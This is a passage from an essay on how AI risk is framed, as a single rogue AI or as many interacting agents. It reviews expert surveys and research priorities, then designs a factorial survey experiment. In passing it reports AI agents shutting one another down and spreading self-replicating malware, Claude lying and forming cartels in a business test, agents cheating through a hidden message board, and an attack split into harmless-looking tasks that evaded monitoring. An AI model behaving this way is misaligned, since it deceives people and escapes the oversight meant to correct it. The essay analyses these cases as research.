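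Even then, the result would have shown the effect of giving people a real example instead of a warning from executives. To test whether the number of agents matters, Engagious would have had to tell some people that one AI caused the incident and others that 700 did. The summary also gives no scores or numbers of participants, so the size of the effect is unclear. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so one person's horror can influence the others.

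Support for policy depended much less on fear. In the first round, participants backed six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

- government tests of AI systems for risks;
- mandatory reporting of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" at AI companies for use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
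- more say for citizens over data centres.

This fits the evidence that people can become more worried without changing what they want done, though here the support came before the worry. A more frightening story might make these measures feel more urgent, but people would like them without it.

The list doesn't show which framing people had in mind. A kill switch fits the idea of one dangerous AI, but it would also have worked on 700 agents run by one company. Incident reports would be useful in either case. Many people probably supported the data centre measure because they were worried about their own neighbourhood. How the policies were presented seemed to matter more, since conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

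There appears to be no poll that used the same questions shortly before and after the incident, which could show whether it changed opinion outside the focus groups. The results of such a poll would also reflect everything else that happened in between. They might show very little change, because most of the people Engagious spoke to in mid-August had never heard of the attack.

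## Whether experts give too little weight to distributed scenarios

Experts choose what to research, test and regulate, so it matters more if they overlook distributed scenarios than if the public does. To show that experts overlook them, you need a measure of how much attention these scenarios get and a standard for how much they should get.

One way to judge whether experts neglect distributed scenarios is to compare the attention each danger gets with how likely experts think it is. If they thought distributed scenarios made up a third of the risk, but only one safety paper in fifty dealt with them, that would suggest neglect. The split could still be sensible, though, because effort should go where it does the most good, which may not be the likelier danger. Suppose that £10 million of research would cut the chance of a single-agent catastrophe from 10% to 9%, or the chance of an equally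 bad distributed one from 5% to 3%. The money would do twice as much good on the distributed danger, even though that danger is half as likely. With other numbers, it would do more good on the single-agent danger. Nobody has such figures for real research, so we have to use experts' stated beliefs as a rough benchmark.

### What experts believe

In 2021 three researchers sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened. One scenario, labelled "Superintelligence", was the takeover by a single system often associated with Bostrom's book. Two others came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

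The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". As a group, these specialists gave Christiano's gradual scenario about as much weight as the single-system one. Most individuals were less even-handed. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and at least one person gave each scenario 70% or more. Their median confidence in their answers was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

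Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. They may have done so because they began to take a new scenario seriously, even if they still found this one plausible. The estimates were shares of a fixed total, so raising one meant lowering at least one other.

The survey had serious flaws. Its definition of an AI catastrophe included disasters that a better use of AI would have prevented, so a nuclear war in 2050 could count if a well-designed AI would have stopped it. It's unclear how many respondents read the question that way. The scenarios could also overlap. The answers are five years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what experts think today.

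Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, and tend to believe that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

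Neither cluster is about distributed danger. In the example of ten firms that all end up poorer because each one automates, every AI could be a perfectly controllable tool. An expert could hold the "tool" view of each system and still fear the overall result, but could not express that through any of Field's nine statements. A few experts expressed it anyway when Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people think it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" than about evil AI. These comments were optional, so they don't show how many others agreed.

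A much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, can't fill this gap. It collected predictions from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and Field reports that roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. But a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show whether a researcher was imagining one AI, a thousand AIs or a slow loss of jobs and political influence.

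#### A study with a category for multi-agent risks

More useful evidence comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, including "multi-agent risks" (conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems). For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

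Assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, experts gave AI misalignment, in which an AI acts against human goals or values, a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put all 24 risks at 5% or higher, and only five above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their figure was between 5% and 10%, which is more than half the figure for misalignment and possibly above it.

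Experts rated "competitive dynamics" as more serious. This category covers races in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe without new mitigations at 16.6%, about the same as misalignment. Its average severity, 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of all the risks.

These are not probabilities of human extinction. The flash crash of 2010 wiped out about ten times the study's $100 billion threshold, although investors soon recovered most of the loss. The experts may also be more worried than most, since some nominated themselves and all of them rated only risks they claimed to know about.

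A bigger problem for comparing the two framings is that the categories don't separate one agent from many. One expert, explaining a rating for *misalignment*, expected an ecosystem of narrow AIs within five years, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, rather than a "single, superintelligent AI". This expert thought many smaller failures were more likely than one total failure, and so put less probability on the extremes. The same average includes the rating of another expert, who feared that misalignment might go undetected during a critical early period.

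The comments on multi-agent risks were just as varied. One expert worried less about the sudden rise of a first AGI than about "coordinated, distributed AI systems" that divide up work and move too fast for people to oversee. This scenario is closer to Karnofsky's army of cooperating copies than to three companies' uncoordinated programs. Another expert thought that multi-agent systems mostly make other risks worse, and that measures such as transparency would help. If many experts reason this way, they may have counted the danger under cyberattacks or misalignment, so a modest score for multi-agent risks would not mean they had overlooked it.

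Another comment included both framings. This expert feared that society would come to depend on "millions of autonomous AI agents" whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen and which nobody could simply switch off, but also listed misalignment as a top concern, "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons".

The study probably understates gradual dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the thresholds than a slow social change doing so. The five-year limit also matters, because gradual disempowerment could be well under way by 2030 without having killed anyone or caused an identifiable financial loss.

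Still, there is no sign that experts are uninterested in distributed scenarios. Of the 272, 109 listed multi-agent risks as an area of expertise, compared with 125 for misalignment. When everyone chose up to three top concerns from the full list, the most common after weapons and cyberattacks were the concentration of power and large-scale disinformation. In a survey of 350 experts by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, the top concerns included disruption to jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them, none of which requires a rogue AI.

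Even people who work on existential risk don't seem to want a greater focus on rogue AI. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leaders in the field asked attendees where they would direct more or fewer resources, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. Of these, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI. Critics pointed out that the organisers had circulated memos arguing for more work on AI-assisted power seizures, and that some attendees may have meant "more of everything" while others assumed a fixed budget.

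### How much attention distributed risks get

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None of the papers was mainly about multi-agent safety.

Delaney and colleagues counted zero papers on multi-agent safety partly because of how they searched. They looked on the companies' websites, and searched a large online archive for papers with certain words in the title and a first author from one of the companies. This missed some relevant papers, including DeepMind's "Melting Pot 2.0", a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues cite four relevant works from 2022 and 2023 with DeepMind authors. If they had counted all four, multi-agent safety would have ranked above research on power-seeking AI and on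 honest AI, which had three papers each. A wider search would presumably have found more papers on those topics too.

The companies weren't publishing much about rogue AI either. Of the 80 papers, 39% were about improving the human feedback used in training, and 24% were about working out what happens inside a model. Only four were on the topics closest to rogue AI: three on power-seeking and one on building deliberately misaligned models to study them. None was about keeping an untrusted model under control. Some of the other work may eventually help with rogue AI. Better feedback methods, for example, are partly meant for AIs whose work people can no longer judge unaided.

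#### What has changed since 2024

Companies have since begun to publish more on groups of agents. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same software and told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

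The tests that companies report when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card, appear to have changed less. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only multi-agent tests in system cards were some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anderson doesn't say how many system cards this claim is based on, and works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports multi-agent safety research and so has an interest in calling it neglected. But the claim is specific enough for anyone to check against the cards.

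Vending Bench Arena shows why tests with more than one business might be worth running. In it, Claude lied, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels, which a test with only one business could not have revealed. Anthropic traced the behaviour to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

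Anderson also argues that AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate failures that affect many copies of a model at once. This claim is harder to check because Anderson offers no alternative estimate and calls Anthropic's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable. The disagreement is mostly about whether that assessment will remain accurate as AI improves.

#### Laws and policies

To measure attention in policy, MIT researchers had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents on how well they covered each risk in the taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues used. This allows a rough comparison between what experts believe and what policymakers write about:

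| Risk | Experts' estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic mitigations | Coverage in governance documents |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 12% | Among the five least covered |
| Concentration of power | 11% | Among the five least covered |
| AI misalignment | 9% | In between |
| Multi-agent risks | 5–10% | Among the five least covered |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 5–10% | Among the five most covered |
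| Loss of privacy | 5–10% | Among the five most covered |

Policymakers cover multi-agent risks less than security flaws or privacy, although experts rate all three as similarly dangerous. This is the best evidence of a gap between how dangerous experts think a risk is and how much attention it gets. But the gap is larger for the concentration of power, which experts rate as more dangerous and policymakers also rarely cover, so neglect is not specific to risks that involve many AIs.

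The comparison has several weaknesses. Most of the documents are English-language proposals from the US government, so they don't represent the world. The language model sometimes scored a document as covering a risk just because it contained language about governance, and MIT treats the scores only as a guide to broad patterns. Lawmakers also have good reasons unrelated to catastrophe to write about privacy, since data leaks already harm people. And a law can help with multi-agent failures without mentioning them, for example by requiring companies to report incidents.

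Counts like this also depend on which categories are used, and gradual disempowerment has no category of its own. Among the nearest categories, "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" is one of the five least covered in governance documents, but loss of human agency, inequality and competitive dynamics are not. Delaney and colleagues' count covers only technical research on building safe AI, so it would miss much of the research on gradual disempowerment, which would be economics or political science. The people who call gradual disempowerment neglected may well be right, but they are relying on their impression of the field.

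### Possible explanations

Researchers might avoid multi-agent safety because they expect to make little progress, but there is some evidence against this. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored areas of AI reliability and security research by multiplying their importance by their tractability. An area with 5 for importance but 2 for tractability would score only 10 out of a possible 25. Research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly, so experts presumably thought it was both important and feasible. They separately classed eight other areas as important but too difficult for a two-year project with $10 million.

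Commercial incentives are a more convincing explanation. Delaney and colleagues point out that when one company's AI causes an accident, everyone knows whose reputation should suffer. When several companies' AIs cause it together, blame is less clear and regulators may struggle to write a suitable rule. A company therefore gains less by preventing that kind of accident. But customers want agents that work well with other agents, which gives companies a reason to study how agents interact.

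This explanation fits the blackout caused by three companies' programs much better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, in which every agent belonged to OpenAI. It suggests that companies will study failures among their own agents but neglect failures between their agents and a competitor's. The Anthropic experiment with conflicting Claude agents is consistent with that. But Delaney and colleagues inferred the incentives from general reasoning about reputation, regulation and usefulness, and didn't test whether those incentives had influenced what the companies chose to study.

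Companies may also overlook multi-agent risks because they test the product they are about to release, which is usually a single model. Testing it alongside a competitor's model could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns. These obstacles aren't insurmountable, since several leading companies already cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum.

Checking one task at a time can miss real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for a spying campaign. The group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the tasks as parts of an attack. Testing agents separately could also miss such an attack, even when they all run on the same model.

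The explanation most relevant to framing is that influential stories about a single AI have shaped what experts work on. Such stories do seem to shape what people remember. The researchers who ran the 2021 survey later thought that labelling one scenario "Superintelligence" had probably been a mistake, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and this was just the one most people remembered.

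The published research doesn't fit this explanation very well. If stories about rogue AI had set the companies' agenda, you would expect more than three papers on power-seeking and at least one on controlling untrusted models. Many AI researchers also don't know the theory behind those stories. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew at least "a fair amount" about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (Field's summary says that only 21% had *heard* of it, but the detailed results don't support that.) But safety specialists knew more about it, and they are the most likely to choose which safety problems to study.

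### Should the safety of single systems come first?

A defender of the current priorities could say that groups of AIs consist of individual AIs, so researchers should make the individual AIs safe first. The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the other agents' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI had trained its models not to cheat, the swarm might not have formed.

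Testing a single agent may also reveal much of what a group can do. Anthropic found that swarms discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents did, after adjusting for how much text the models had processed. Anderson replies that groups have a greater advantage in real attacks, where working in parallel lets them do more before anyone responds. Anderson also cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that it is currently easy to prevent bad ideas from spreading from agent to agent.

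A group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that would each accept human correction can form a group that wouldn't. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent using the same model. Making each agent safer would still help, but researchers would need to test the group to know whether it was enough.

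The defence therefore justifies spending more on single systems than on groups, but it doesn't justify ignoring groups until single systems are safe. Companies already train agents to work in teams, and according to Anderson they have strong incentives to do more of it. OpenAI believes this kind of training contributed to the Hugging Face attack. If researchers wait until single-agent safety is solved, many such teams will be in use before anyone has studied them properly.

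### Did framing cause the gap?

There is no evidence that describing AI risk as a single agent caused any of this neglect. The closest thing to a test is part of Field's survey, in which experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. The texts were a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk.

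The experts' views moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant differences between the texts. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly spread. With groups of that size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was about *d* = 0.85 or larger. The texts also varied in subject, tone and author, and Field didn't choose them to compare one AI with many.

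Neglect of distributed scenarios could also have caused the single-agent framing. If companies test and release one model at a time, the documents that experts read will describe single models, and "the AI" becomes the natural way to talk about the danger. Funders and companies may now pay more attention to multi-agent safety because reports of the Hugging Face attack described hundreds of agents. But they would have reason to do so even without those reports, because more of the companies' customers are putting agents to work together.

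## An experiment that would isolate the effect

A fairly simple experiment could show whether the number of AIs matters to readers. The design below is an original proposal that nobody has run. It varies the number of AI systems and the number of companies that build them, which stories about AI usually change together. The harm, speed, intent and length stay the same.

### Four versions of one blackout

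Each reader would get this text, with one of four phrases in the gap:

> Four bids to run a region's power grid tied, so the regulator drew one at random. The bids differed only in how many AI systems would run the grid and how many companies would build them. The winning bid offered [...]. On a July evening a year later, the system kept using the grid's reserve to cut costs, and after four minutes none was left. Operators saw it happening but could not stop it, and two million people lost power. Neither the company nor the system intended a blackout.

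| | One developer | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | one AI system, built entirely by one company | one AI system, built jointly by three companies |
| Three AI systems | three AI systems, all built by one company | three AI systems, each from a different company |

"System" and "company" become plural where necessary, and all four texts have the same number of words.

Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. Comparing one AI from one company with three AIs from three companies would take two texts instead of four, but it couldn't show whether readers were reacting to the extra AIs or the extra companies. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts an old dispute about such designs. Neyman thought they work very well if the factors don't interact, and Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can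 show whether they do.

The random draw, like the assassin's bullet in the democracy experiment, is meant to limit what readers infer. Without it, they might assume that a region with three AI systems is richer or has a more careful regulator. Dafoe and colleagues found that a lottery in a story about childcare places worked less well, and suspected that readers who learned they had won assumed there were many places. The blackout text therefore gives the number of bids and describes how they differ.

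Researchers should still check what readers infer, by asking about things the draw could not have changed, such as how wealthy the region was ten years earlier. The answers should be about the same for all four texts. Readers may also think that three systems are harder to switch off than one, but that belief follows from the number of AIs, so it is part of the effect.

The draw makes the numbers conspicuous, so readers may guess what the study is about. This may not matter much. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, which reports studies with more than 12,000 people, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants what the researchers were looking for, and it didn't change the effects. A bigger worry is that readers may find a jointly built AI odd and react to the oddness.

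A control group would read about a storm that cuts power to the same number of people. This would show how much difference mentioning AI makes. Another group could read about one AI system with no mention of who built it, to test whether leaving out the company protects the company from blame.

### More than one story

An effect found only in a blackout story might be due to something peculiar to blackouts. Wells and Windschitl warned in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that an experiment with too few examples may not test the idea it is meant to test. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks five to ten well-chosen examples are often more than enough, provided that researchers report the result for each.

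Simonsohn reanalysed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to get him help rather than see him punished.

Six stories would be reasonable, perhaps about a power grid, a hospital, a port, a bank, a railway and a water supply. Each could also have a second version in which the AIs cause the harm on purpose, with each reader given one version at random. Research on enemies and on robot groups suggests that readers may react differently to three AIs that share a harmful aim.

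### What to ask

Readers would rate their concern about AI and how likely they think such an event is in the next ten years. A ten-point scale would be better than one with a middle answer, because someone who chooses the middle answer both times may have become slightly more worried without the survey detecting it. In a recent Pew survey, 37% of people chose the middle answer (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

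Questions about policy have a different problem, because many measures are already popular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, which leaves little room for a text to raise support. Asking how strongly people support each of several measures would leave more:

| Fits one dangerous AI | Fits many interacting systems | Fits both |
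|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers to shut down an AI system | Shared liability when several companies' systems cause harm together | Mandatory reports of incidents |
| Licences for the largest training runs | Tests of how different companies' systems behave together | Independent safety standards |

The main policy result would be average support for the first column minus average support for the second. Someone who supports every kind of regulation equally would score zero.

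Readers would rate how much the AI, the developer and the regulator are each to blame, from 0 to 100. Those who read about three companies would rate the companies as a group and then one of them individually. Responsibility has been diluted if that one company gets much less blame than a company acting alone, but not if it gets about as much.

The survey should ask how many AI systems and companies were in the story only after all this, because asking earlier would draw attention to the numbers. Researchers should keep people who answer wrongly in the main analysis. Hou and colleagues used a comprehension test that excluded 63 of the 400 people assigned to articles about language models but only 19 of the 400 assigned to articles about recommendation systems, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they had read.

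Keeping inattentive readers makes the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of readers miss the number of AIs, a true effect of *d* = 0.1 will appear as about 0.08.

The same participants should take the survey again after about four weeks. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reports that most studies find framing effects outlast the first exposure, but how long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. Half the participants could therefore read the opposite version just before the second survey.

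### How many people it would take

A sensible target is to detect an effect of *d* = 0.1. With an effect that size, a random reader of one version would be more worried than a random reader of the other only about 53% of the time. A smaller effect would hardly matter to someone deciding how to describe AI risk.

Let *N* be the total number of people who read the four texts, with answers measured in standard deviations. The average of *n* answers has a variance of 1/*n*. The main effect of the number of AIs compares the half of the sample that read about one AI with the half that read about three, so its standard error is

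$$SE_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N/2}+\frac{1}{N/2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Researchers may also want to know whether extra AIs matter more when they come from different companies. That is a difference between two differences, and it uses four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4\times\frac{1}{N/4}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

As *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, a study has 80% power at the usual 5% significance level if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. In other words, it will then detect the effect four times out of five. The sample needed is

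$$N_{\text{main}} = \left(\frac{2.8\times 2}{d}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{interaction}} = \left(\frac{2.8\times 4}{d}\right)^2.$$

For *d* = 0.1, that is about 3,140 people for the main effect and about 12,500 for the interaction. The interaction requires four times as many people because its standard error is twice as large at the same sample size, and standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

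The "16 times" in the title applies to an interaction half the size of the main effect. Here that would be *d* = 0.05, and detecting it would take about 50,000 people. But an interaction can be larger than the main effect. Suppose that extra AIs raise concern by 0.2 if they come from different companies and not at all if they come from one. The main effect is then 0.1 and the interaction is 0.2, and 3,140 people are enough to detect either. This pattern is quite plausible, since readers may see three products from one company as a single product.

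If researchers code the versions as 0 and 1, the regression's "main effect" may not be the average effect, a problem that also arises in Petersen and Almor's chatbot study. One method in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) avoids this by coding the versions as −1 and +1 and doubling the coefficients. It also defines the interaction as half the difference between differences, which halves both the effect and its standard error, so the study needs just as many people.

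#### What a smaller study would miss

Hou and colleagues compared 366 readers of human-like articles with 352 readers of plain ones. By the same reasoning, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was

$$d = 2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{366}+\frac{1}{352}} \approx 0.21.$$

If the true effect was 0.1, a study of that size had only about a one-in-four chance of finding it. Hou and colleagues also tested whether wording mattered more for one technology than for the other, but they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.42 or more. That comparison was inconclusive for nine of the thirteen outcomes.

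If the 3,140 people were split evenly, each of the six stories would have about 520 readers. That is enough to spot one very unusual story, but not to rank all six. Even if the true effect were 0.1 in every story, at least one would more likely than not appear to show the opposite effect.

#### Asking before and after

Researchers can save money by asking the same questions before and after people read the text. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this with 13,163 Americans. In experiments that compared separate groups, asking the questions beforehand as well typically cut the standard error by about 40%, but it also shrank the effects by about a fifth, perhaps because people tried to keep their answers consistent.

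If an effect of 0.1 shrinks to 0.08 and the standard error falls by 40%, detecting the main effect takes about 1,760 people instead of 3,140, and detecting the interaction takes about 7,060 instead of 12,500. Asking beforehand works for general concern and policy support, but not for blame, because participants can't blame a company for a blackout they haven't read about yet.

### A version for experts

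Experts are much harder to recruit. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included a small experiment with 178 AI researchers in its control group. With two groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.3 or larger. They should therefore use just two texts, one about a single AI from one company and one about three AIs from three companies, and accept that they can't separate the effect of the number of AIs from that of the number of companies.

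After reading, each expert would estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. They would then suppose that it has happened and divide 100% among scenarios that don't overlap:

- one AI system takes control;
- several AI systems take control together;
- people gradually lose control to many systems and institutions, without a takeover;
- people use AI to seize power or to kill on a huge scale;
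- something else.

If experts' answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the study could reliably detect a shift of about six points in any one scenario. A shift that large would be worrying, because an invented blackout is no evidence about how a real catastrophe would happen. Finding no shift would be less informative, since experts have already read many such stories.

### What each position should predict

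People who hold the three positions expect descriptions to affect readers in certain ways, and researchers should write down these predictions before collecting data. The positions themselves are mostly claims about where the danger lies and who should be held responsible for it, which no survey can settle.

| Position | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a single agent | One AI raises concern by at least 0.1 more than three do, and the difference lasts for weeks | Three AIs worry readers as much or more |
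| Describe many interacting systems | Three AIs from three companies shift support towards shared liability and joint tests without lowering concern | Policy preferences stay the same, or concern falls |
| Name the companies | Leaving out the company lowers blame for it, while the number of AIs makes no difference of 0.1 or more | Blame for the company stays the same when the text leaves it out |

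The results could support both of the first two positions if describing one AI frightened people more but describing three made them want laws better suited to the risk. A campaigner would then have to choose between worrying people more and informing them better.

The third position predicts, in part, that an effect is absent, which an ordinary significance test can't establish. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", almost always based on a non-significant result.

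An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers choose that size in advance, here 0.1 in either direction, and run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect is below +0.1, and the other whether it is above −0.1. For 80% power when the true effect is zero, each side of the comparison needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}713 \text{ people},$$

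or about 3,430 across the four texts, slightly more than for detecting an effect of that size. Showing that the interaction is smaller than 0.1 would take about 13,700.

With 3,430 people, only a measured main effect between about −0.044 and +0.044 would count as a null result. A measured effect of 0.06 would be inconclusive, because the true effect could be zero or larger than 0.1. With 12,500 people, a measured effect of 0.05 would be enough to conclude that the effect is real but too small to matter.

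If researchers ask the same questions before and after, they should also tighten the limits to 0.08, because a true effect of 0.1 would shrink to that size.
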